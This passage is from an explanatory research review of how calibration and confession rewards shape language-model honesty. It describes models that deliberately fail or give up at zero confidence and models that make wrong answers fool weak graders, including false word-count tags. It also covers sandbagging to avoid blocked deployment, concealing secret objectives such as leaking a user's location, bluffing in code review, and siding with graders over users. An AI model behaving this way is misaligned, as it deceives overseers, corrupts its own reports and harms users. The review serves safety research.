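where *c* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. Whatever the value of *k*, the best confidence to state is still *p*, and the expected reward is then

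*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*).

An honest attempt with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average, where *k* is the weight on calibration. With *k* = 1, this is *p*², the average RLCR reward. If the answer has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average with *k* = 1, and 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 with *k* = 2. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 either way. Doubling the weight on calibration therefore makes a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than an honest attempt at this question.

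The expression can also be written as *p*(1 − *k*(1 − *p*)), which is positive only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*. An honest attempt therefore beats giving up only if its chance of success is above 50% when *k* = 2, or above 75% when *k* = 4. When *k* is 1 or less, there is no such threshold, and a higher chance of being right always increases the expected reward. RLCR uses a weight of 1, which is the largest value that avoids the threshold.

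The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt under four reward functions. The last column uses the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which penalizes a right answer by −ln *q* and a wrong one by −ln(1 − *q*). Giving up at zero confidence earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Bonus of 1, *k* = 1 (RLCR) | Bonus of 1, *k* = 2 | Bonus of 1, log score |
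|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues' proof that RLCR favours both honesty and accuracy is one case of a more general theorem, in which a right answer earns a bonus λ and the penalty is any proper scoring rule *S*(*q*, *c*). Honest confidence is always best, but the answer most likely to be right is sure to earn the most only if

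*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every *p*.

The left-hand side is the penalty for a right answer at confidence *p* minus the penalty for a wrong answer at the same confidence. The condition therefore requires a right answer to score at least as well as a wrong one at every confidence level.

To see why this condition is right, suppose a model gets slightly better at a question, so that *p* rises a little. The best confidence to state also rises, but near the optimum a small change in stated confidence hardly affects the expected score. The expected score changes mainly because a few wrong answers become right. If right answers scored lower than wrong ones at that confidence, getting better would lower the expected score.

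For the Brier score, the difference between the penalties for a right and a wrong answer at confidence *p* is (1 − *p*)² − *p*², or 1 − 2*p*. This never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 for a right answer is just enough to offset it. For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. At 1% confidence, the penalty is 4.6 points for a right answer and 0.01 for a wrong one. No finite bonus can offset the difference at every level of confidence. With a bonus of 1, Tan and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.648, which means a model scores better by giving up on any question where its chance of success is lower.

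Tan and colleagues extend the theorem to rewards whose bonus varies with confidence. Let *f*(*q*) be the reward for a right answer at confidence *q*, and *g*(*q*) the reward for a wrong one. They prove that a reward is safe from confidence hacking exactly when it meets three conditions:

- *f*′(*q*)/(*q* − 1) equals *g*′(*q*)/*q* at every *q*, which makes honest confidence optimal.
- This shared ratio is never positive, so that greater confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
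- As *q* approaches zero, *f* is at least as high as *g*.

If the ratio is always negative, honesty is the only optimum. RLCR has *f* = 1 − (1 − *q*)² and *g* = −*q*². It passes because the ratio is −2 throughout and both functions start at zero. With *k* = 2, *f* starts at −1 while *g* starts at 0, so the third condition fails. Accuracy-only training passes with a ratio of zero, so it gives no reason to answer wrongly but also no reason to state any particular confidence.

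The third condition can be relaxed if the model is not allowed to state extremely low confidence. Tan and colleagues divide the log score by ln 202, or about 5.3, and suggest limiting confidence to the range from 1/203 to 202/203. Within that range, a right answer always scores at least as high as a wrong one.

The safe rewards are easier to understand as combinations of simple quizzes. Tan and colleagues borrow a quiz from Kalai and colleagues in which a right answer earns 1 point, a pass scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 75% sure. If the same answer is entered in many quizzes with different values of *t*, stating a confidence of 60% amounts to answering in every quiz where *t* is below 0.6 and passing in the others. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is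 a weighted mixture of such quizzes, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, with the amount for right answers at least as large. In RLCR, the weight on each quiz is 2(1 − *t*), so quizzes with smaller penalties count for more. An honest attempt can't do worse than deliberate failure in such a mixture, because passing always scores 0.

Calibration measures can't detect hacking of this kind. Suppose a model trained with *k* = 2 could answer a type of question correctly 30% of the time, but it makes a real attempt only one time in three, writes gibberish otherwise, and always states 10% confidence. It will be right 10% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, and its average reward is −0.08, higher than the −0.12 it would get by always trying and stating 30%. Tan and colleagues warn that a developer may miss the problem if a model gives up only on certain questions while its overall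 accuracy is still rising.

### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues tested the log score on an artificial task designed to keep the model unsure. Each problem has five options with hidden probabilities. The model sees up to five past draws and predicts the next one. The prompt also says that it may answer −1 with confidence 0 if it is really unsure. After training on 10,000 such problems with a correctness bonus and the log score, the model answered −1 almost every time and got none right. The same model trained with RLCR's Brier reward got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. Because the prompt mentioned the −1 option, this test doesn't show that a model would find such an exploit unaided.

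Tan and colleagues provide evidence from ordinary questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of the model used for RLCR, on mathematics and HotpotQA. Their version of HotpotQA removes two random paragraphs from each question, which makes the question harder if the answer depended on them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training with different rewards.

| Reward | DeepMath-103K, easy | DeepMath-103K, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | Original HotpotQA | BigMath, hard |
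|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 53.1 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 | 32.3 |
| Bonus and Brier, *k* = 1 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 | 31.2 |
| Bonus and Brier, *k* = 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 | 31.9 |
| Bonus and log score | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 | 27.5 |
| Bonus and log score divided by ln 202 | 53.3 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 65.4 | 31.4 |

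On the modified HotpotQA, the model trained with *k* = 2 lost more than half of its right answers to hard questions but only about a sixth of those to easy ones. The algebra predicts this, since honest attempts lose points mainly on questions where they are likely to fail. The log score has a higher threshold, and training with it lost more right answers at every level of difficulty.

Training on DeepMath-103K, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, led to a total collapse. The algebra for single questions doesn't fully explain this, because the accuracy-only model got 53% of the easy problems right, slightly above the 50% threshold for *k* = 2. Timing may explain the rest, since the threshold applies to the model's current ability, which is lower early in training. Once the model stops trying to answer, its samples contain no right answers for training to reinforce. Damani and colleagues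 worry similarly about rewards that give partial credit for "I don't know", because a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop exploring them.

Exploitable rewards did little harm on the other two datasets. This is unsurprising for the original HotpotQA, where the model's average accuracy is above both thresholds. The result on the hard BigMath problems is more puzzling, because the model gets only about a third of them right, yet *k* = 2 barely lowered its accuracy. Perhaps the model nearly always solves some of these problems and almost never solves the rest, so giving up on the rest would barely lower its accuracy. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

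Damani and colleagues also saw no sign of hacking in their own run with the log score on HotpotQA. The model got 59.5% right, against 62.1% with the Brier reward, and its ECE was 0.07 instead of 0.03. They scored this run on questions with all the necessary paragraphs present, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only when paragraphs were missing. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since Tan and colleagues' log-score model lost two-thirds of its accuracy even on easy questions. Damani and colleagues think that hacking depends on the mix of questions and the size of the model. If so, finding no hacking in one run with an exploitable reward gives little assurance that another run will avoid it.

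The hacked responses are not always deceptive. By the end of training, Tan and colleagues' model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, a reasonable reply when the relevant paragraph is missing. The harm is that the model also stopped giving answers that would have been right. Developers may reasonably disagree about whether a model should guess at low confidence or say that it lacks information, but they should decide this deliberately, not as a side effect of how they set *k*.

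### Safe rewards are not all equal

Even among rewards that meet all three conditions, the formula affects which mistakes a model makes. RLCR's reward penalizes a confidence ten points too high exactly as much as one ten points too low. Tan and colleagues also tried a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, with *f* = *q* and *g* = *q* + ln(1 − *q*), which penalizes overconfidence more heavily. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by about 0.039, while stating 70% lowers it by about 0.019. They ranked eight rewards by how heavily each penalizes overconfidence, and models trained with the lighter penalties tended to be more overconfident. This held across three models, with one exception that they attribute to badly formatted responses.

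Removing the incentive to fail, as the hybrid reward does, doesn't guarantee accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, the model trained with the hybrid reward got only 33% of the easy problems and 29% of the hard ones right, compared with 53% and 42% after accuracy-only training. One possible reason is that the reward for trying is positive but very small. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns an average of 0.05 under the hybrid, 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under accuracy-only training. Because reinforcement learning relies on noisy samples, it may be slow to learn from such a small reward.

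RLCR has a milder form of the same weakness. Raising the chance of success on a very hard question from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the accuracy-only reward but less than 0.01 to the RLCR reward. In practice, Tan and colleagues' model lost only about two points of accuracy on DeepMath-103K with the RLCR reward.

### Forecasts that the forecaster can make come true

Deliberate failure is more serious when the self-report is about an action rather than an answer. Suppose an agent (a model that carries out tasks) states how likely it is to finish a job before it starts. It succeeds with probability *a* if it tries its best, but it can also fail on purpose. If its only reward is the negative Brier score, an honest forecast followed by real effort earns −*a*(1 − *a*) on average, while forecasting certain failure and then failing earns 0. Even an agent that could do the job 90% of the time would lose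 0.09 by trying.

As before, a bonus for success helps. If finishing earns 1 and the Brier penalty has weight *k*, effort beats sabotage only when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*, so a weight of 1 or less removes the incentive to sabotage. But the bonus only helps with the outcome it rewards. If the agent also forecasts whether a user will accept its advice, and earns nothing when the user does, only the Brier score applies to that forecast. The agent can then improve its score by making the user's response more predictable.

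Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in people. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company that runs a prediction market on whether its product will be released successfully. An employee who bets against the release can profit by sabotaging it. The paper identifies the proper scoring rules that never reward such behaviour, but with *n* forecasters, their worst-case cost is roughly proportional to *n* times that of an ordinary scheme.

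The standard theory does not address this problem. McCarthy's 1956 work on scoring rules explicitly assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues drop that assumption. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public, and ask whether an honest forecast earns the best score.

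Their example is a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers react, so the forecast changes the actual probability. In their formula for this reaction, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling. Publishing 10% makes the chance of a run 10%, and publishing 90% makes it 90%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 in both cases, so the score does not favor the forecast that makes a run unlikely. Applying the Brier score to their formula gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.054, to a forecast that a run is certain. That forecast is inaccurate, because the actual chance rises only to 94.6%, and it is the most damaging, because no other forecast makes a run as likely.

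For every strictly proper scoring rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case where the only honest forecast scores worse than another forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. For yes-or-no events where the forecaster has limited influence, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

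Other remedies change the setup as well as the scoring formula. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to its theoretical model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson) considers a decision-maker who asks an expert what would happen under each possible action. An expert scored on accuracy has a reason to steer the decision towards the most predictable action. Scoring several experts against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss, removes that reason. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies an expert who both recommends an action and forecasts its result. This is close to the position of an AI model that picks an answer and rates its confidence in it.

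The training method also affects whether forecasts are honest. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some procedures lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts, such as repeatedly refitting a forecaster to the outcomes that followed its previous forecasts. Each refit treats those outcomes as given, so it doesn't favour forecasts for their effect on the world. Reinforcement learning on the realized score lacks this protection, because a forecast that makes itself come true earns a high reward and the model becomes more likely to repeat it. Their evidence and Chan's come from mathematics and numerical simulations, which establish what these rewards favour but not how often a trained language model would discover that behaviour.

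### How people game scores

People also shade their forecasts away from what they believe when the scoring rewards it, most simply in a competition. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 60% chance, and only the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If one states 60%, the other can state 61% and have a 60% chance of winning, by their shared estimate, whereas stating 60% would only tie. The Brier score is still proper, but the prize depends on rank, so slight exaggeration is the better strategy.

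A platform that ranks its forecasters can also reward them for misleading rivals, because this makes their own forecasts look better by comparison (*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, 2021). The paper also raises the problem of forecasts that change events. If people respond to predictions about an Ebola outbreak, the most accurate prediction may not be the one that leads to the fewest deaths.

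People can also exploit a scoring rule by choosing what to forecast. The volunteers in Chang and colleagues' tournaments decided which questions to answer. Unless the scoring corrected for difficulty, a volunteer could get a low average Brier score by picking only events that were almost certain to happen or not to happen. This is the human counterpart of confidence reward hacking, except that the forecaster avoids hard questions instead of answering them badly.

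Fear of losses also distorts reports. Suppose someone is paid 1 minus the Brier penalty, and their satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment. If they believe an answer has a 90% chance of being right, their best report is about 83%, because the lower report reduces their loss if they are wrong. Reinforcement learning optimizes the average reward, so in principle it gives a model no such incentive to hedge, and in this respect a proper scoring rule suits a model better than a person.

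Researchers on human testing also knew that honest confidence and good answers need separate incentives. Tan and colleagues trace part of their theory to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who in 1966 analysed a test in which respondents list possible answers and give a probability for each. In the version Tan and colleagues describe, respondents earn an extra fixed reward if the correct answer is on the list. The 1966 paper also proposed a truncated log score, which resembles the limited range of confidence that keeps the log score safe for models.

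People and models can both exploit a scoring rule. The main difference is how easily they find an exploit. A trainee would have to notice the flaw in the formula and decide to use it, whereas reinforcement learning can pick up an exploit that appears in a sample by chance. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and *k* = 2. If one of its 32 responses is "Unknown" at zero confidence, that response earns 0 while the honest attempts average −0.12 at best, so the update makes "Unknown" more likely. Training repeats this comparison on thousands of questions.

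People also normally try to answer the questions they are asked, even though the reward formula doesn't require it. A trainee who wrote "banana, 0%" two hundred times would know that they had missed the point of the exercise, so human calibration training can leave this expectation unstated. A model may have picked up a similar habit from human text and earlier training, but in Damani and colleagues' Brier-only run, a model that had already been trained to answer correctly lost that habit.

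Gaming a scoring rule can do more damage when a model does it. A person who games a tournament spoils one set of forecasts, but a model that has learned to give up on a type of question will do so in every conversation that raises it. Its calibration curve, which is what an experimenter would discuss with a human trainee, still looks excellent. Tan and colleagues found the problem by sorting questions by difficulty and comparing accuracy at each level with that of a model trained only for accuracy.

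## What happens when the grader of a self-report can be fooled?

When the grader makes mistakes, a model gets the most reward by predicting the grader's verdict rather than by judging whether its own work is right. If training also teaches the model to write wrong answers that pass, the confidence that maximizes its reward on those answers rises, while the model still looks well calibrated in the grader's records. Human calibration training avoided this harm because trainees answered questions whose answers they couldn't influence. As a partial remedy, OpenAI has proposed a separate reward for confessing faults. It worked well in a test where the faults were easy to check once the model had pointed them out, but it is still disputed whether it works for faults that are hard to check even then.

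### Predicting the verdict instead of the truth

RLCR needs a verdict on every answer. For trivia or arithmetic, an answer key supplies a fairly reliable one. Graders of computer programs or long reports make more mistakes. Suppose the grader passes wrong work at rate *a* and fails right work at rate *b*. An answer with probability *p* of being right then passes with probability

*s* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

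The training program calculates the Brier score from the grader's verdict, so the best confidence to state is *s*, the probability that the grader passes the answer, instead of *p*, the probability that the answer is correct. The scoring rule is still proper, because *s* is the true probability of the event it scores.

With *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, the best confidence to state is 0.475 + 0.15 = 0.625. A model that stated its true 50% would score slightly worse. The same error rates give these values for other answers:

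| Chance of being right | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best confidence to state | 36.5% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 75.5% | 88.5% |

The model should overstate its confidence when its chance of being right is below about 86%, and understate it above that. This looks like the human tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but here it comes entirely from the grader's errors.

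As long as the error rates are the same for every answer, the damage is easy to repair. The stated figures still rank answers correctly, so AUROC doesn't change. A developer who has measured *a* and *b* on a sample of carefully checked work can recover the true probability as (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

But reinforcement learning can change the error rates. If the reward is the RLCR formula applied to the verdict, the highest expected reward is *s*², so anything that makes an answer more likely to pass increases it. The model can become right more often, which raises *p*, or it can make its wrong answers more convincing, which raises *a*. With the error rates above, on a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, raising *p* by ten points makes a pass 6.5 points more likely, while raising *a* by ten points makes it 9 points more likely. Raising *a* increases the reward more than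 raising *p* by the same amount on any question where *p* is below 35%.

Now suppose training raises *a* from 0.3 to 0.6 while *p* stays at 50%. The best confidence rises to 77.5%, which is also the share of such answers that pass. A calibration curve drawn from the verdicts lies exactly on the diagonal both before and after training, even though the model's overconfidence has grown from 12.5 to 27.5 percentage points.

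Discrimination can get worse too, because some answers fool the grader more easily than others. Suppose a plain answer has a 50% chance of being right and is in a style that passes 10% of the time when wrong. The model maximizes this reward by stating about 53% confidence. For a polished answer with a 30% chance of being right, in a style that passes 60% of the time when wrong, the best stated confidence is about 71%, so the model is rewarded for stating more confidence in the answer that is less likely to be right.

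This failure is harder to notice than the deliberate wrong answers that some calibration rewards encourage, because persuasive wrong answers raise the accuracy that the grader records instead of lowering it. A developer can find the problem only by checking some of the work with a better grader than the one used in training.

People also learn what an examiner wants to hear. A student who notices that an examiner likes a certain theory may put it in every essay, and may come to expect good marks for weak arguments. But the student usually knows that a good mark doesn't make an argument true, and later meets other examiners and other consequences. A model trained against one fallible grader is closer to a student who has only ever had one examiner. People couldn't please the grader this way in the classic calibration exercises, because wording couldn't change the right answer to a question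 such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people.

### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get accurate self-reports from a model that may be gaming its grader. After answering, the model receives a request for a confession, a second output in which it lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate grading model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test can keep the reward for cheating and earn a second one for admitting it.

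A model that fools the grader of its work might also fool the grader of its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession grader's reward, though they do not claim that this grader is impossible to fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. The model earns more reward on average by using the trick. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time. But a model that knows how it tricked the tests can show what it did, and if the grader accepts that admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than lying.

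The argument also assumes that an admission is easier to verify than a whole answer, because the grader only has to examine the admitted fault instead of searching for every possible one. Barak and colleagues add that the more blatant and deliberate the misconduct, the easier it should be for the model to supply convincing evidence of it.

They tested this with a task in which the model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, such as 12 and 18 in alternation. A weak model that was bad at counting graded both the answers and the confessions. The model under training found that it could write the required number in brackets after a sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. The weak grader became worse at spotting failures as training went on, so *a*, in the terms used above, was rising. According to OpenAI, the model's accuracy seemed to improve when the weak grader judged it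 and fell when a stronger one did.

The confessions, by contrast, became more accurate during training, even though the same weak model graded them. Eventually the model admitted nearly every failure to meet the word counts. In the published example, it tagged its sentences with false counts, then confessed that it had tried to meet the requirement and failed.

This is good evidence that a grader can be too weak to judge an answer and still strong enough to reward an honest account of it. But the task is a favorable test of that idea, because once the model has said which sentence is too short, even a grader that counts poorly can check the claim. Neither post describes a run with the same weak grader and no reward for confessing. Such a comparison would show how much of the improvement came from that reward.

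OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on several sets of tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of the cases, it would have failed to confess to roughly 22% of its misconduct. OpenAI reports that almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

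In a later comparison, using a somewhat improved version of the training, Barak and colleagues asked another model to sort confessions into five types, ranging from naming the misconduct as a failure to denying it happened. Training made the model more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure, when there was misconduct to confess. It made little difference otherwise, because the model was already mostly accurate in those cases.

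After training, the model's confessions seemed to get worse on one test, where they were less likely to count as full admissions. The test measured sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. It gave the model a reason to sandbag by warning that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found that most were borderline, because the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. That description is reasonable, since the admission was true but incomplete. Still, the motive distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary mistake, and an overseer would want to know it most.

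OpenAI presented this work as a proof of concept that used relatively little data and computation. A limited search of developers' 2026 system cards, which describe how they tested new models, found no results from confession training at a larger scale.

### When silence pays

Training encourages a model to confess only if the grader is more likely to accept an honest admission than a false denial. When the fault is subtle, the grader may be more likely to accept the denial.

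Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement in a way that is hard to find and hard to explain. If it confesses only a few trivial faults, the grader would notice the omission one time in 200. If it explains the tampering, the grader would misunderstand one time in ten and mark the confession as inaccurate. With a reward of 1 for an accepted confession and 0 for a rejected one, the model would average 0.995 by leaving out the tampering and 0.90 by explaining it. It can mislead the grader simply by saying that the work is fine, because checking that claim is as hard as checking the work itself.

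One response is to penalize omissions heavily. Here the penalty for a discovered omission would have to exceed 19 for honesty to score higher, and a penalty that large is dangerous when the grader raises false alarms. If the grader wrongly accused 1% of blameless models of hiding something, a blameless model would score only about 0.80 on average for a truthful report. It would then score higher by inventing a fault whenever the grader was more than 80% likely to believe it.

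A developer can also give the grader more time and computation than the model had, which helps the grader notice more and misunderstand less. If the model can't tell which omissions the grader will catch, admitting everything is safer. A developer can also plant subtle opportunities to cheat, so that the grader knows what an honest confession should contain. This works only if honesty about planted faults carries over to faults nobody planted, and a capable model may learn to tell the two apart. These safeguards work best against blatant tricks and for models no more capable than their graders, and worst when the grader can't understand the model's work.

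In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied the trade-off between a safe falsehood and a risky truth by training small models to judge whether a Python function contained a bug. A model that called the function correct always received a fixed reward, because the grader did not check that answer. A model that reported a bug also had to give an input on which the function failed, and it was rewarded only if that input really exposed the bug. A model could therefore bluff by calling a faulty function correct, and it would always be rewarded.

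Bottman and Oblomkov's simplest prediction is that a model stays honest if the reward for a working example, multiplied by the model's chance of finding one, is greater than the reward for bluffing. One of the models found working examples 73.5% of the time before training, so the reward for the honest answer had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. They tested the prediction on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the safe answer was "I don't know". No run above the threshold collapsed, which they define as the model being honest on 20% or less of the relevant items. Runs below it usually collapsed, unless the model got better at finding valid evidence before bluffing took over.

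In one of the logic tasks, the model stopped reporting the right answer but still represented it. A simple classifier could still identify that answer from the model's internal activations.

Increasing the reward for honesty helped only up to a point. When the expected reward for the honest answer was three times that for the bluff, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Calling a correct program buggy could never be rewarded, because no input could expose a bug that wasn't there. The models had carried the habit over from faulty programs, where it was rewarded. A large reward for confessing might similarly teach a model to confess to things it hasn't done. These models were judging other people's programs, not reporting on their own conduct, so the experiment supports the logic of the objection but doesn't show how often confessions would fail.

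Leaving admissions out of the reward means there is no grader to fool, but how often the model admits failure can then vary widely between training runs. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, first taught a small model to say so when it had failed an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it with a reward for solving puzzles only. They repeated this 20 times with different random seeds. Across runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of its failures.

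The rate of admitting failure ended higher than it started in ten of the 20 training runs and lower in the other ten. The outcome depended heavily on chance. In the most extreme of eight tests, Feng and colleagues saved one training run halfway, resumed it ten times with different random sampling, and got admission rates from 11% to 88%. Even small rounding differences in the computer arithmetic could change how a run turned out.

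Feng and colleagues also repeated the procedure with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt did determine this, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. So a behaviour that the reward ignores can drift, even if it has nothing to do with honesty. They lessened the drift by penalizing the model for moving away from its original behaviour when it failed, although in the small models this reduced accuracy on the puzzles somewhat.

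### Honesty or thoroughness?

Even where confession training clearly improves self-reports, it may not make the model more honest. The model was already fairly accurate before training, its remaining errors came mostly from confusion, and much of the gain came from answers changing from "unsure" to "failed". Training that only taught the model to check its work more carefully and list more objectives would produce the same results. Those skills would still be useful, but they would offer little reassurance that a model would report something it had reason to hide. To find out whether training makes a model more honest, researchers need cases where the untrained model knows the truth but reports something else.

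In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary job and a secret objective, and told it not to reveal the secret. For instance, it might have to organize a day trip while also sharing the user's location with an outside address. When they questioned the untrained model, it always denied having a secret objective.

The training used 385 simple factual questions unrelated to secrets, each in two versions. The model answered correctly in one version and falsely in the other. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. After training on these 770 short examples, the model admitted its secret objectives almost every time when asked directly, and hardly ever claimed to have one when it didn't. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secrets detected with the share of admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Under further questioning,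 it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It still carried out its secret objectives as successfully as before.

Unusually, the method trained the model to give the false answers as well as to admit them. Li and colleagues tested whether this mattered by placing the false answers in the conversation and training only the admissions. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and questioning recovered no details on any of them. The effect partly returned when they added an instruction to answer falsely, which brought the false answers closer to the model's own behaviour.

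Their explanation is that the first version gave training something to correct. Before any training, the model judged its own answers correctly 99% of the time, so training it to do so could teach it little. Teaching it to give false answers lowered that figure to 72%, and the training on admissions then had to reverse the drop. If this is right, confession training that rewards a model for honest reports it would have given anyway does little for its honesty elsewhere.

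In the same work, Li and colleagues made another training set from very hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the gain in honesty disappeared when they trained the model to call those answers false, which they were, but much of it returned when they trained the model to call them true, as it apparently believed. An answer key with no errors can therefore still be a poor grader of honesty, because an honest report matches the model's belief and graders can usually check only whether it matches the facts.

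Li and colleagues discuss two weaknesses in the results. First, the secret objectives were written in the instructions, so the model only had to repeat them. An objective acquired during training might be much harder to describe. Second, admitting the secret meant disobeying an instruction, and the trained model was somewhat less obedient in general. It followed system instructions that conflicted with a user's request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues consider the drop in obedience unlikely to be the main cause of the admissions.

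Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied a wider range of lies told by versions of Anthropic's Claude. In two of their five settings, an ordinary model was under pressure to lie, for example because a user hinted at a harmful purpose. In the other three, the researchers had trained the model to deceive. One of these models followed coded instructions and denied knowing about them, and another concealed a goal it had acquired in training.

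The researchers then trained each model on unrelated examples of honesty. In a typical example, an AI car-repair adviser had been told to play down safety problems, but told the truth about its instructions when a user asked. The average share of honest responses in the five settings rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the researchers also prompted the model to be honest. Training on unrelated material such as code and web text had a smaller effect, so the gain didn't come simply from the models forgetting how to lie. The researchers also had evidence that the models already knew the truth, so greater thoroughness can't easily explain the gain.

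That evidence is weaker for the models trained to deceive. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that we often cannot verify that such models believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to give wrong answers may have come to believe them, or may produce them with no belief either way. Wang and colleagues used a model that solved mathematics problems well only when a password was present, and they acknowledge that it may not have realized that its answers without the password were wrong.

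These results support the general idea behind confession training more than its particular design. Honesty learned in cases that humans can check partly carried over to cases where the training provided no supervision. It carried over least where concealment would be most worrying. The model with a hidden goal responded honestly only 36% of the time after honesty training.

Wang and colleagues also tried to train a separate honest mode with all the ordinary assistant's knowledge but without its tendency to lie. The model sometimes lied in that mode too, and the mode did no better than plain honesty training. They used imitation of examples rather than reinforcement learning, so this doesn't refute the confession method, but it suggests that giving a self-report a separate label and reward may not keep it honest. *Split Personality Training* (2026) takes the separation further by putting the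 honest persona in an add-on set of weights that stays switched off in normal use. Training the persona then can't alter the main model's behaviour, whereas confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers.

### Siding with the grader

The argument so far assumes only that training reinforces whatever the grader accepts. A model might also learn to act on beliefs about what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and offers a way to measure it. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception.

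The researchers trained two copies of one model on invented articles, papers and textbook passages. The first copy's texts described graders who rewarded one style of Python code and a developer who preferred another. The second copy's texts reversed the two styles. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy used the first style 80% of the time and the second used it 30% of the time, the model would have favored the style that graders reward by 50 percentage points. Because the two copies have opposite beliefs about which style that is, familiarity with a style can't produce the result by itself.

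Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that contained no safety training. As the run went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over both users and the developer. The differences stayed small when the choice was between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer. As a check, they measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on tasks. It scored 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

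The method also worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a forbidden tool, then faced a task it couldn't complete without that tool. The researchers had led one copy to believe that graders reward finishing the task by any means, and the other to believe that they reward honest failure. These beliefs had little effect on the model's honesty early in the run but a large effect late in the run. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave the same result.

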